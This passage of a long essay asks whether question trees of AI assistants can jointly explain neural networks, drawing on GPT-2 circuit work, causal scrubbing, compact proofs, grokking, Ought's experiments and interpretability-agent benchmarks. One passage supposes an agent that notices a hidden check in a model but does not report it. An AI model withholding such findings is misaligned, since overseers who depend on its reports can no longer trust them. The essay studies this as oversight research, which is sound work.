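3. Three *name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To make sure they hadn't missed any name movers, the researchers ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. They called the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, but one had attended more to the first "John" and copied that. An assistant who studied this head in the intact model could have described it accurately without suspecting that it could take over from a name mover.

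The MLP layers are an even closer match for Mira and Tom's mistake. In an initial investigation, the model still did the task well when any one of the last eleven of its twelve MLP layers was removed, but it couldn't do the task when all eleven were removed together. Eleven assistants assigned one layer each would have reported that their layer was dispensable, and someone who simply added up the reports would have dismissed nearly every MLP layer in the model.

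A head's role in this circuit can also differ from the one it is known for. Researchers already knew about *induction heads*, which predict B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. GPT-2 small uses two of them here to locate the first "John", so a correct general description of induction heads would have misled Ines.

Still, the combined explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, it should make more errors when both are. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent. The prediction came from the steps together and not from a report on any single head, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought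 of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

Researchers were still using the task in 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* examined the same model, partly because it gets some of these sentences wrong. The model was right 79.7 per cent of the time in that study. This figure is probably lower than in 2022 because Wang and colleagues only checked which of the two names the model gave the higher probability. Even for this well-known circuit, an account of how the model succeeds does not explain why it sometimes fails.

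### Counting the combinations

The obvious fix is to test heads together as well as separately. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads make 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, which one assistant could test in about 81 hours at 15 minutes a pair. But if three heads can each do the same job, testing pairs would miss this, because removing any two leaves the third to do it. To be certain, the team would have to test all 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which would take the assistant about 1,900 years. A computer that tested one subset a second would take just over two years. For all 144 heads, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many for any computer to test.

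A better-designed intervention can avoid some of this work. Wang and colleagues first found the name movers by patching only what each head sends directly to the output, so other heads could not react. The three name movers stood out in this test, even though removing them had little effect.

A team can also use what it already knows about the heads. Wang and colleagues sorted theirs into seven classes by function, and seven classes have only 128 combinations. To check that the circuit included everything the model uses for the task, they removed the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the results:

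incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here C is the circuit running on its own, M is the whole model, and F is the average logit difference. If the explanation is complete, the score should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random selection of heads from the circuit or a whole class of heads. The researchers then ran an automated search that added heads to K one at a time to maximise the score, which reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Sorting the heads by function had made the test practical, but the high-scoring sets that the search found usually mixed heads from several classes and made no obvious sense.

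Checking only that the circuit's outputs match the model's wouldn't have revealed the problem. The 26 heads on their own came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference, while a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the *negative* name movers (heads that make the right answer less likely), came within 0.1. Someone comparing the two circuits only by their outputs would have chosen the smaller one, even though it left out more of the heads involved.

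### Small errors in many reports

Assistants will also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose a reader combines ten reports, each 95 per cent likely to be right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 26 reports, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that all ten are right, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to be right.

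The mistakes may well not be independent, especially if the assistants are copies of one model. The chance that every report is right ranges from 95 per cent, if all ten assistants misread the evidence on the same occasions, to 100 − (10 × 5) = 50 per cent, if no two mistakes ever coincide. Shared mistakes therefore raise the chance that every report is right, but they also make it less likely that one assistant will catch another's error.

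The whole answer can also be more reliable than this estimate, because some reports may not affect it and a reader can sometimes spot a mistake by comparing reports, as Ines did when Tom's account of the attention gave 3/4 instead of 1/2. If such checks corrected four out of five mistakes, each report would be 99 per cent reliable and the chance that all ten were right would rise to about 90 per cent. But Mira's and Tom's measurements were both right and their combined explanation was still wrong, so the combination needs testing even when every measurement is correct.

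### Testing the whole explanation at once

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test whether explanations of a network's parts add up to an explanation of the whole. An explanation of a network implies that many changes to its activity shouldn't affect the behaviour it explains. The tester makes all these changes at the same time and measures how well the network still performs.

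To illustrate the method, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses an imaginary network that reads three numbers and answers whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D answers yes if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number don't matter. Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7:

- The explanation implies that A should treat 5 like any other number above 3. The tester replaces A's activity with its activity on 8, 0, 4.
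- B gets its activity from some other input whose second number is above 3, such as 1, 9, 2.
- C gets its activity from an input chosen at random.

If the explanation is right, D should still answer yes. For a longer explanation, the tester works backwards from the output and makes the same kind of replacement at every step.

This would have caught Ines's mistake. Her explanation implies that neither head matters, so the tester would replace the activity of both with activity from unrelated texts, and the model would stop answering "March". Ines wouldn't have to try all the subsets. However, she would learn only that something was wrong, not which report caused the error.

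Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a row of parentheses is balanced. The first claim about this network named three heads that deliver information to the output and described what they check. The second claim traced where two of these heads get their information, and the third did the same for the remaining head. On a scale where 100 per cent is the network's normal performance and 0 is its performance when the labels are shuffled, the scores were:

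| Claims tested together | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The first two tests lost 12 and 16 points, and the test of all three claims lost 28, which is exactly the sum. So the errors in the second and third claims didn't cancel out. If the first claim caused part of the loss in each of the first two tests, the combined loss was slightly larger than the sum of the three claims' separate losses.

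Redwood Research also tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The first version kept only 35 per cent of the performance. Allowing connections that the simple account had ruled out raised this to 86 per cent. For example, the revised account let the head compare three consecutive words instead of one, and let the earlier attention layer affect what the head looks for and what it copies. Much of what the simple account left out was how the two layers interact.

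Causal scrubbing can still pass a false or incomplete explanation. If an explanation leaves out heads that lower the model's performance, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, the test may remove their effect and make the model perform better, which can hide other gaps in the explanation. The test also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can be slow too, because the number of paths to follow may grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

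The scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, regretted having thought he knew how to interpret them. An explanation that keeps half the performance might be missing various minor factors, or it might be fundamentally wrong. He later said the poor scores had led the team to abandon interpretability. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher pointed out that the method had worked fairly well on toy and tiny models, including networks that do modular arithmetic.

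*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. The tests associated with this theory, like those in Pîslar and colleagues' addition experiment, include replacements that should change the output in a particular way, whereas causal scrubbing only makes replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. A combined explanation seems less likely to pass by luck if it has to predict the new output. Ines could use both kinds of test.

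### Proofs and what they leave unexplained

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues also test a whole explanation. Their networks, which output the largest of four numbers, have a part that determines where the network attends, a part that determines what it copies, and a direct route from the last number to the output. The proof has to cover whatever remains unexplained, so it assumes that this remainder takes the values that would most reduce the network's accuracy.

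Better understanding of a network leaves less of it unexplained. For example, Gross and colleagues found that each step up in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number comes last, so the proof can cover many inputs at once. They counted about a billion quantities as unexplained when they ran the network on every input, compared with between about 4,000 and 16,000 for their shorter proofs. They couldn't find a shortcut for the copying part, apparently because they didn't fully understand how it works.

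Combining the parts weakens the guarantee even when every report is correct. Suppose two parts of a network both add to the score for the right answer, and how much they add depends on whether some number in the input is odd or even:

| Number | First part adds | Second part adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Even | 1 | 5 | 6 |

One assistant correctly reports that the first part always adds at least 1, and another reports the same of the second. Together, these reports guarantee only a total of at least 2. If the network needs a total of 4 to answer correctly, the reports don't prove that it always answers correctly, even though it does, because they don't rule out the impossible case in which the same number is even for the first part and odd for the second.

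Gross and colleagues solve this by moving the predictable share of the second part's contribution, its average for each kind of number, into the first question. The first assistant now works out 5 + 1 and 1 + 5 and reports a minimum of 6, and the second reports that nothing is left over. In the real proofs, this change raised the guaranteed accuracy from about 35 to about 70 per cent with roughly the same amount of computation. They got this improvement by splitting the calculation better, using only what they already knew about the network.

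Explanations of the parts don't always add up to an explanation of the whole. In these networks, a large table determines how much attention each number gives to each other number, and it is the product of several smaller tables. The large table is simple as a whole, because its main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next one. But simplifying each small table separately and assuming the worst about what was left out gave a worthless guarantee, with a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

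A simpler sum shows how this can happen. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of 0.01, each of which may push the result up or down. The total error is 100 if they all push the same way, but typically about 1 if their directions are random. A proof has to allow for an error of 100 unless someone can show that the errors don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why they don't that a person could understand. They suggest researchers might do better with an estimate of what typically happens, which is the kind of explanation ARC is looking for.

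In a question tree, assistants could therefore explain each small table almost completely, and the reader could still guarantee nothing about the network. Multiplying the tables together solves this problem in a network with one layer and one head. In a large model, it would mean going back to the calculation that the assistants had divided up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A checking program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. This would suit a question tree well because it grades the assembled answer rather than the separate reports. But if the unexplained leftovers compound as they did for Gross and colleagues, a good explanation of a large model could get a very low grade.

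### Searching for the worst combination

Nobody can test every combination of parts, but researchers can search for the most damaging ones, as Wang and colleagues did. Redwood Research suggested adding an opponent to causal scrubbing. The opponent could make the explanation more specific in whatever way most affects the score, and so point out anything important that the explanation leaves out.

Braun and colleagues' 2026 parameter decomposition already uses a search of this kind to choose the parts. If the search works, it can't count both of Mira and Tom's heads as unimportant, because removing them together would change the answer. This is probably the most useful recent response to the problem of redundancy, since the parts the assistants receive have already been through some joint tests.

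But requiring an explanation to withstand such a search can also make it much longer. The princess example then needed 150 subcomponents instead of six. If a tree had one assistant for each subcomponent, and every report were 95 per cent likely to be right, with independent mistakes, the chance that all 150 were right would be about 1 in 2,200.

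## Whether finding an explanation requires one mind to see the whole

Causal scrubbing and compact proofs can test an explanation of a network, but somebody has to think of the explanation first. The third claim behind the hypothesis is that assistants can do this piece by piece. It's easy to doubt, because discoveries often seem to happen when someone has spent weeks with a problem and an idea about the whole thing finally comes to them. As an argument against factored cognition, this has four premises:

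1. The right explanation of a network is an idea about the whole network, and a list of facts about its parts won't contain it.
2. To think of that idea, someone has to have much of the evidence in mind at once.
3. No assistant in a question tree can hold that much.
4. Reports can't make up for this, because they leave out the details that would have suggested the idea.

If all four are true, a tree could find the explanation only by luck or by trying every candidate, and a realistic budget is too small to try them all.

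### How a network adds with waves

The modular addition network is a good test of these premises because its explanation is nearly complete and hardly anyone would have guessed it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, which it at first only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

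The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock with 12 hours, where 7 + 8 should give 3:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At 30 degrees per hour, 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240.
2. Add the angles. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn and 90 degrees more.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and 90 degrees. The cosine is 1 when two angles match and falls as they move apart, so 3, whose angle is 90 degrees, scores 1.

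The neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. Repeating the calculation at another speed fixes this. At 150 degrees per hour, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the two scores are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five speeds, which they call *key frequencies*. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

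cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the speed. The attention and MLP layers do the multiplication, and the last weight matrices turn the results into a score for each possible answer.

### What somebody had to notice

The first clue was that the output of every part of the network rises and falls regularly as the input numbers increase. The paper's contributions list credits Tom Lieberum with finding this pattern and Neel Nanda with working out the algorithm from the weights. Nanda told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that he had tried really hard to understand the fully trained network.

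The first premise seems right here, since no single neuron adds the numbers and the explanation is about how all the parts work together. But in 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula built from waves of a single frequency accounts for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. An assistant who studied just one of these neurons could have found the first clue that the network uses waves.

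The assistants would have had to look at the neurons' activity in the right way, though. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a pure wave of frequency 42, completing 42 cycles while a number goes from 0 to 112. Its activity for the numbers 0 to 5 is then 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00 and 0.63, which looks random. The slowest key frequency, 14, gives a peak about every eight numbers, which anyone who plotted the activity would see. Nanda and colleagues found 44 neurons with this frequency. So asking the assistants for a table of each neuron's activity might reveal nothing, but asking them to plot it and describe the curve would produce 44 reports of a regular wave.

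An even better question would be whether the weights look simpler in some other form. Data analysts have a stock of standard transformations for this, and an assistant could apply each one to the table that converts input numbers into vectors and report how many large values remain. Whoever asked the question wouldn't need to have thought of the Fourier transform, which is among the best known of these and splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. It would stand out in the assistant's report because only 6 of 56 frequencies have a noticeable strength.

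The rest of the investigation could then go like this:

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the input table look simpler under any standard transformation? | Yes. A Fourier transform leaves six frequencies. |
| Do later parts of the network use the same frequencies? | They use five of the six. |
| How could waves help to add numbers that wrap around? | A wave can record an angle, and angles wrap around when added. |
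| Can the last layer read cos(w(a + b)) from the neurons? | Yes. This accounts for 93 to 98 per cent of what it reads. |
| Does the network need these frequencies? | Yes. Removing any of the five makes it much worse. |

Only the third question requires insight, and a person can answer it knowing only that the network works with waves and that its task is clock arithmetic. A mathematician might answer it in 15 minutes. The second premise therefore looks too strong for this network. Nanda can't have held all the evidence in mind either, since the activity of 512 neurons on every possible input comes to about 6.5 million numbers. He had a computer condense it, and an assistant can do the same.

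It's easy to write a tidy list of questions when you already know the answer. A team without it would have asked many others first, and some of those would have looked just as sensible. The case is also favourable because the network is tiny and does a single task with well-known mathematics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies networks that learn a wider family of operations, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Even for modular addition, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), researchers have found models without attention that use algorithms independent of the trigonometric identities. Analysts knew about the Fourier transform long before anyone trained a neural network, but another network might rely on something nobody has thought to look for.

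### Explanations that simply appear

Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays about factored cognition, says that working on a hard problem feels like waiting for the right explanation to appear. He can choose which subquestion to think about, but he relies on his brain to come up with the answer. Ideas can also appear to someone who has been given one small question, so his experience counts against a question tree only if finding the explanation requires absorbing a great deal first.

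Harth has a helpful way to tell when this is likely. He suggests that a task is a subproblem if its solution is short, where the solution is whatever someone working on the larger problem needs to know about it. In chess, someone might spend an hour on a single bishop move and report only that it's terrible. If they spend the hour on the whole position, they come away with dozens of impressions about possible moves that they can't sum up in a line. The first job is easy to delegate in a tree, but delegating the second takes much more effort.

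He also thinks that people can attend to only a few things at once, and that learning a subject mostly means packaging its details so that they no longer need attention. If he's right, a lone researcher works under nearly the same limit as an assistant, but has spent weeks making good packages, such as "this neuron has frequency 14". A tree would also have to make these packages and write them down for newcomers. Harth admits that people often don't know how to split a topic well until they have thought about it a lot.

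### Workers who last one day

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Christiano how a tree of workers could build up ideas that none of them had time to learn. He imagined workers who know arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra in a day, but who stop at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error. Yudkowsky picked this example because it has no everyday counterpart. You can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but no metaphor is enough to let someone design a network with Hessian-free optimisation.

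He allowed that the workers could carry out by hand a program intelligent enough to make the discovery. But then they would understand it no better than a dog trained to operate the machine. Their good intentions wouldn't help, since they couldn't tell whether the program was using its discovery for good or ill. So either the idea is small enough for some worker to understand, or the workers together have found something that none of them understands. In the second case, an overseer would only have replaced one opaque system with another.

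Christiano replied that amplification isn't supposed to do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, and that he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and testing them.

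Yudkowsky's workers know less than most assistants would. The person who answers the third question about the addition network already has years of schooling, which the tree doesn't have to supply. The objection matters more for a network whose mechanism involves concepts nobody has learned yet. Suppose understanding it requires a new branch of mathematics that takes a month to study. The tree might even write the textbook, but no assistant could read it in the 15 minutes each one has.

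### Ten minutes each

Ought had begun to study this kind of problem with people in the same year. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* describes two web applications, Mosaic and Relay. Mosaic makes people work in a tree of questions and answers, while Relay lets them divide the work however they like. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans reported the results of the Relay experiment in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Each player worked for ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen them. One problem asked how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind.

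The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. The average of 72 minutes per problem might have been enough for one person to solve many of them, but the players spread their time very unevenly. The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because one wrong line of code was still there at the end. No player had both understood the problem and read the code closely enough to find the error.

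One participant described opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but had no clear next step. Sometimes just reading it took the full ten minutes. The same participant made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

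Goldhaber and Evans conclude little from this. The players were inexperienced, nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and better strategies might have emerged with practice. A chain also differs from a tree, where someone can hand out several questions and read all the answers. Supporters of amplification add that they never expected small groups of people to solve hard problems this way, and that they always planned on much larger trees with AI assistants. That's fair, but then the experiments can't confirm the hypothesis either. The two difficulties the players ran into (little time left after reading, and errors that nobody is in a position to notice) could also grow with the size of the project.

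### What reports leave out

The fourth premise would matter less if assistants knew what to put in their reports. Often they can't know, because a detail may become important only after somebody has the right idea. A commenter on Harth's essays compared factored cognition to a meeting where everyone presents a report and then leaves. In an ordinary meeting, someone who tried a plan last week may mention it only when a colleague suggests the same plan. An assistant in a question tree can't do this because it has already reported and left.

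When somebody proposes an idea, the person at the top of the tree can send it to every assistant and ask whether it fits what they have seen. For the addition network, the person could ask, "How well does a wave of a single frequency describe your neuron?", and 433 of 512 assistants would report a good fit. The other 79 would show where the idea is incomplete. This round of questions is easy with AI assistants, since a fresh copy can open the same pointers and look again. So the fourth premise is much weaker once there is an idea to send round, but it still applies before anyone has one.

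Another commenter conjectured that explaining neural networks suits factored cognition unusually well, because developers can train a network to have narrow channels between its parts. If little information passes between two parts, a short report can describe all of it. But as with OpenAI's sparse models, this only helps with networks trained for the purpose.

### Agents that work for hours

Ought's 15-minute limit looks less natural in 2026, when AI agents can work on some tasks for hours. The addition network has only about 226,000 weights. One agent could run every analysis in the table above, and several dozen failed ones, without assistants, so the third premise is false for networks of that size.

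Larger networks still have to be split among agents, but into fewer pieces if each agent works longer. If one agent needed an hour for the addition network and the effort grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 20 billion weights would take it about ten years, and the effort probably grows faster than that. Ten thousand assistants working for 15 minutes each put in 2,500 hours in total. About 312 assistants could do the same amount by working for eight hours each. The number of pairs of reports that somebody might need to compare would then fall from about 50 million to about 49,000, so somebody would be far more likely to notice that two findings are related.

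An agent can also work for hours without keeping all the evidence it has found in mind. Goldhaber noticed that returning to his own project after a week away puts him in a relay with his past self. An agent that has to condense its earlier notes to make room for new ones has a similar problem, though it can choose what to keep.

Most evidence that agents can make good use of long working periods comes from tasks with a clear test of success. METR, which evaluates AI agents, reported in its *Research Update* (2025) that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 38 per cent of a set of software tasks according to automatic scoring. It concluded that such scoring overestimates agents' abilities, because code can pass and still have missing tests, poor documentation or other faults that would stop a project from accepting it. Newer agents are much stronger, but automatic scoring is especially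 hard to design for explanations of a network.

Longer tasks make discovery more plausible, but they also lose some of what made the tree attractive to an overseer. An agent that spends eight hours on a network will learn a lot about it and report only some of that, which Ought's rules were meant to prevent.

### Searching for an interpretation

Christiano's reply to the argument from insight is that the tree may not need an insight if it can carry out a search. Training is itself a search, which finds a program that predicts the training data well. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he considers such a program, f, and asks how an overseer could come to know everything it knows, as ascription universality requires. He goes through four kinds of computation:

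| Kind | What the program does | How an overseer could keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | It takes a few logical steps from facts and rules, such as "Bob's eyes twitch more when he lies". | Confirm that the rules account for the past data, then follow the steps. |
| Modelling | It simulates a situation, perhaps atom by atom, and reads off the result. | Find out which patterns of atoms correspond to which people and objects. |
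| Alien reasoning | It uses a method that works but is unlike human reasoning. | Work out what its internal quantities stand for, using its record of success. |
| Deliberation | It designs a new method, g, because it has reasons to expect g to work. | Learn those reasons first, then treat g as the next program to understand. |

If f models a room with Alice and Bob in it by simulating atoms, the overseer has to connect the simulated atoms to the people. Christiano proposes searching through possible links between the two levels and keeping those that explain facts the overseer already knows. He hopes this won't be much harder than the search that found f. The simulation has to explain facts about people in order to predict them, so it must already contain part of the link.

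His example of alien reasoning is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a large table whose rows and columns stand for uncertain facts. Each entry should be the probability that its row's fact and its column's fact are both true, so the table must satisfy certain rules. For instance, if it's certain that the central bank has cut interest rates, the probability of "rates cut and market up" must equal the probability of "market up". Many tables satisfy all the rules. The program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table, and outputs the entry for the stock market.

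The overseer sees a table of numbers with unlabelled rows and a forecast that is usually right, and has to discover that row 31, for example, is about interest rates. An assistant who received only that row would find this very hard, because the program set its values together with those of all the other rows.

There is an argument for why this method should give sensible forecasts, but Christiano doesn't think an overseer can count on finding it. Finding the argument is an extra problem that might be much harder than finding the program, a version people could follow might be much longer than the program, and some methods that work may have no such argument. He hopes instead that the overseer can search for labels. The right labels would explain both why the table obeys rules that match known facts about the world and why the forecasts come true. With the wrong labels, at least one of these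 would be a coincidence. He calls this discussion pretty speculative, and says he worries much more about opaque computations that "just work" than about deliberation, where there are at least reasons to uncover.

For the addition network, a search of this kind looks quite feasible, since trying every standard transformation on the weights is a small version of it. In general, the hope faces two problems. First, training gets feedback at every step, but a search for labels may not. If the overseer has 40 of 1,000 rows right, the labels may explain the data no better than random ones would. Second, it can be much easier to make something than to take it apart. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, yet nobody has recovered the factors of RSA-2048. There is no particular reason to expect training either to produce or to avoid puzzles of that kind.

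### How hard it is to find a circuit

Some mathematical results seem to rule out an efficient search. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding a small circuit that is enough to reproduce a network's output is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to match the network on a single input or on every possible input. If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of either problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

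The proof starts from a famous hard problem, which is to decide from a list of people and their friendships whether k of them are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network that has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For ten people with 20 friendships, the network has 32 neurons, and it has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons if and only if four of the people are all friends with one another. Anyone who could always find the smallest sufficient circuit quickly could therefore also solve the friendship problem quickly.

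They also show that the problem remains hard when the circuit is small, when the weights are limited in size, or when an approximately smallest circuit would be enough.

These results don't support the case for holistic insight, though, because they apply to any method, whether people or machines carry it out. A genius who could see the whole network would face the same difficulty as a tree. The results also concern the worst case, using networks built only to encode the friendship problem, and trained networks might be much easier. Finding the best possible weights for a network is also NP-hard in general, yet developers train useful networks every day. The theorems cover only multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. An explanation also doesn't have to use the smallest circuit. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small was useful even though nobody proved it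 was minimal.

The results do undermine any confidence that a search *must* succeed because the network is fully visible, so Christiano's hope has to rest on something about trained networks in particular. Researchers are still looking for cases where they can have both automation and guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

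### Finding an explanation and checking it

In the single-input version of the circuit problem, finding the circuit is hard but checking it is easy: run the circuit and the network on that input and compare. (Checking a circuit on every possible input can take far too long.) Explanations of real networks show a similar gap. Once somebody had suggested that the addition network uses waves, the remaining work was easy to divide. Nanda and colleagues ran checks such as these:

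| Check | Effect on the network's error |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with the wave formulas that describe them | It rises by 3 per cent. |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that match waves of a + b | It falls by 77 per cent. |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the final scores | It falls by 70 per cent. |

An assistant could run any of these after reading one paragraph about the idea. The error falls in the last two because the network computes its answer with the waves, and the rest is mostly noise. Later researchers could also reuse the idea without rediscovering it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same analysis to a diffusion model that does its sums with images, and finds the same trigonometric identities.

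But checks can only test explanations that someone has already proposed. Researchers often look for circuits in large language models by starting from an algorithm and searching for the parts that carry it out. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that this method can't find an algorithm that nobody specified in advance. It adds that different methods of analysis can yield different circuits for the same behaviour, so more than one explanation may pass the checks.

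By 2019 Ought had switched from experiments in which people divided up a task to experiments in which they divided up the evaluation of an expert's work. In one of these, described in January 2020, participants judged short arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. They caught some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

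This suggests a compromise in which someone who has studied the whole network, perhaps an agent that has worked on it for days, proposes an explanation and many assistants test it. The third claim would then be false as stated, because the assistants didn't discover the explanation, but an overseer might still get a correct one. The compromise misses any mechanism that nobody proposes. If a model contains a check for the factors of RSA-2048 and the long-running agent doesn't think of that possibility, or thinks of it but doesn't report it, the assistants will confirm everything else and never test for the check.

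## Experiments in which agents explain networks part by part

The first AI systems that explained parts of networks worked on one part at a time, so nobody had to combine their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes how such systems became more independent. In the approach of Bills and colleagues (2023), researchers chose the experiments, and a language model described the pattern in the words that activated a neuron. MAIA, a "multimodal automated interpretability agent" from 2024, designed its own experiments and used the results to improve its hypotheses. Work on single parts has continued with systems such as NeuronScope (2026), which uses several agents to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026)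 presents InterpAgent, which tests its hypotheses about a feature with interventions and records every test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave connecting these explanations with the circuits that use the features to future work.

These systems answer the kind of question that belongs at the bottom of a question tree. In 2026 two groups gave agents whole circuits to explain, which required splitting the question and combining the answers.

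### Eighty-four small circuits

Khan and colleagues, whose agents explained frac_prevs, tested those agents on 84 similar circuits with 163 components in total. The circuits do small jobs such as counting, sorting and spotting spam keywords. Each circuit comes from a readable program, so the researchers could work out what every component should do.

They made the first split themselves, by telling their system, HyVE, which components belong to the circuit. HyVE then takes the components in turn and asks a language model to do three things with each:

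1. *Observe.* The model writes and runs code that records the component's attention or activations, without changing anything.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposes a role for the component that fits what it saw.
3. *Validate.* It designs an intervention that could prove the hypothesis wrong, and runs it. If the hypothesis fails, the model goes back to the second step and takes the failure into account. After three failures it keeps its last guess as a tentative answer.

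When HyVE has been through all the components, the model gives each one a label and a one-sentence description, then describes the task that the whole circuit performs. Four models took this test:

| Model | Correct labels | Component descriptions (0 to 1) | Whole task correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
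| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. A component description could earn half marks if it got the main role right but some of the mechanism wrong. The grades agreed well with those of two human judges on a sample of the descriptions.

Someone who knew only the most common label for each type of component could label 64 per cent of the components correctly without examining any of them. Three of the five labels apply only to MLP layers, and the other two only to attention heads. Of the 120 MLP layers, 72 are "mappers", which transform each position separately, and of the 43 heads, 32 are "aggregators", which summarise several positions. Always giving these two labels would therefore be right for 104 of the 163 components. The descriptions are a better measure than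 the labels, and the best model scored 0.59 on them.

Most of the trouble came at the third step, testing. The hypotheses of GPT, Claude and Gemini followed fully from their observations for 16 of 17 sampled components, but their tests were weaker. In the network that spots spam keywords, one agent guessed that an MLP layer collects information from earlier words. It planned to disturb the layer and see whether the network got worse. The guess was wrong, because an MLP layer processes each position separately. The planned test could only show whether the layer matters, so it would not have revealed the mistake.

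Human raters judged GPT-5.4's tests to be the best designed, though they agreed with one another only moderately on this. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed, while Claude wrote less probing tests but code that nearly always worked. A team could presumably have one model design the tests and another write the code, but HyVE doesn't divide the work this way.

Khan and colleagues also removed steps to see how much each contributed. Without the validation step, Gemini's score on whole tasks fell from 83 to 69 per cent, Claude's from 75 to 65 and GPT's only from 63 to 60. Without the observation step, Claude's score fell to 57. A model that never intervened on the network could still describe most of the tasks correctly.

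Claude was the most expensive model, at about $148 for the whole benchmark, or about 90 cents per component. At that price, a tree with one question for each of 10,000 components would cost about $9,000. Components of large models are harder to explain, so they would probably cost more, but the price alone doesn't rule out a large tree.

### How much the agents had to combine

We can learn much more from the benchmark about explaining components than about recombining the explanations. Its circuits have 1.94 components on average. Some have only one, and the largest has ten. Two components give one pair of reports to compare, whereas the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small give 325 pairs.

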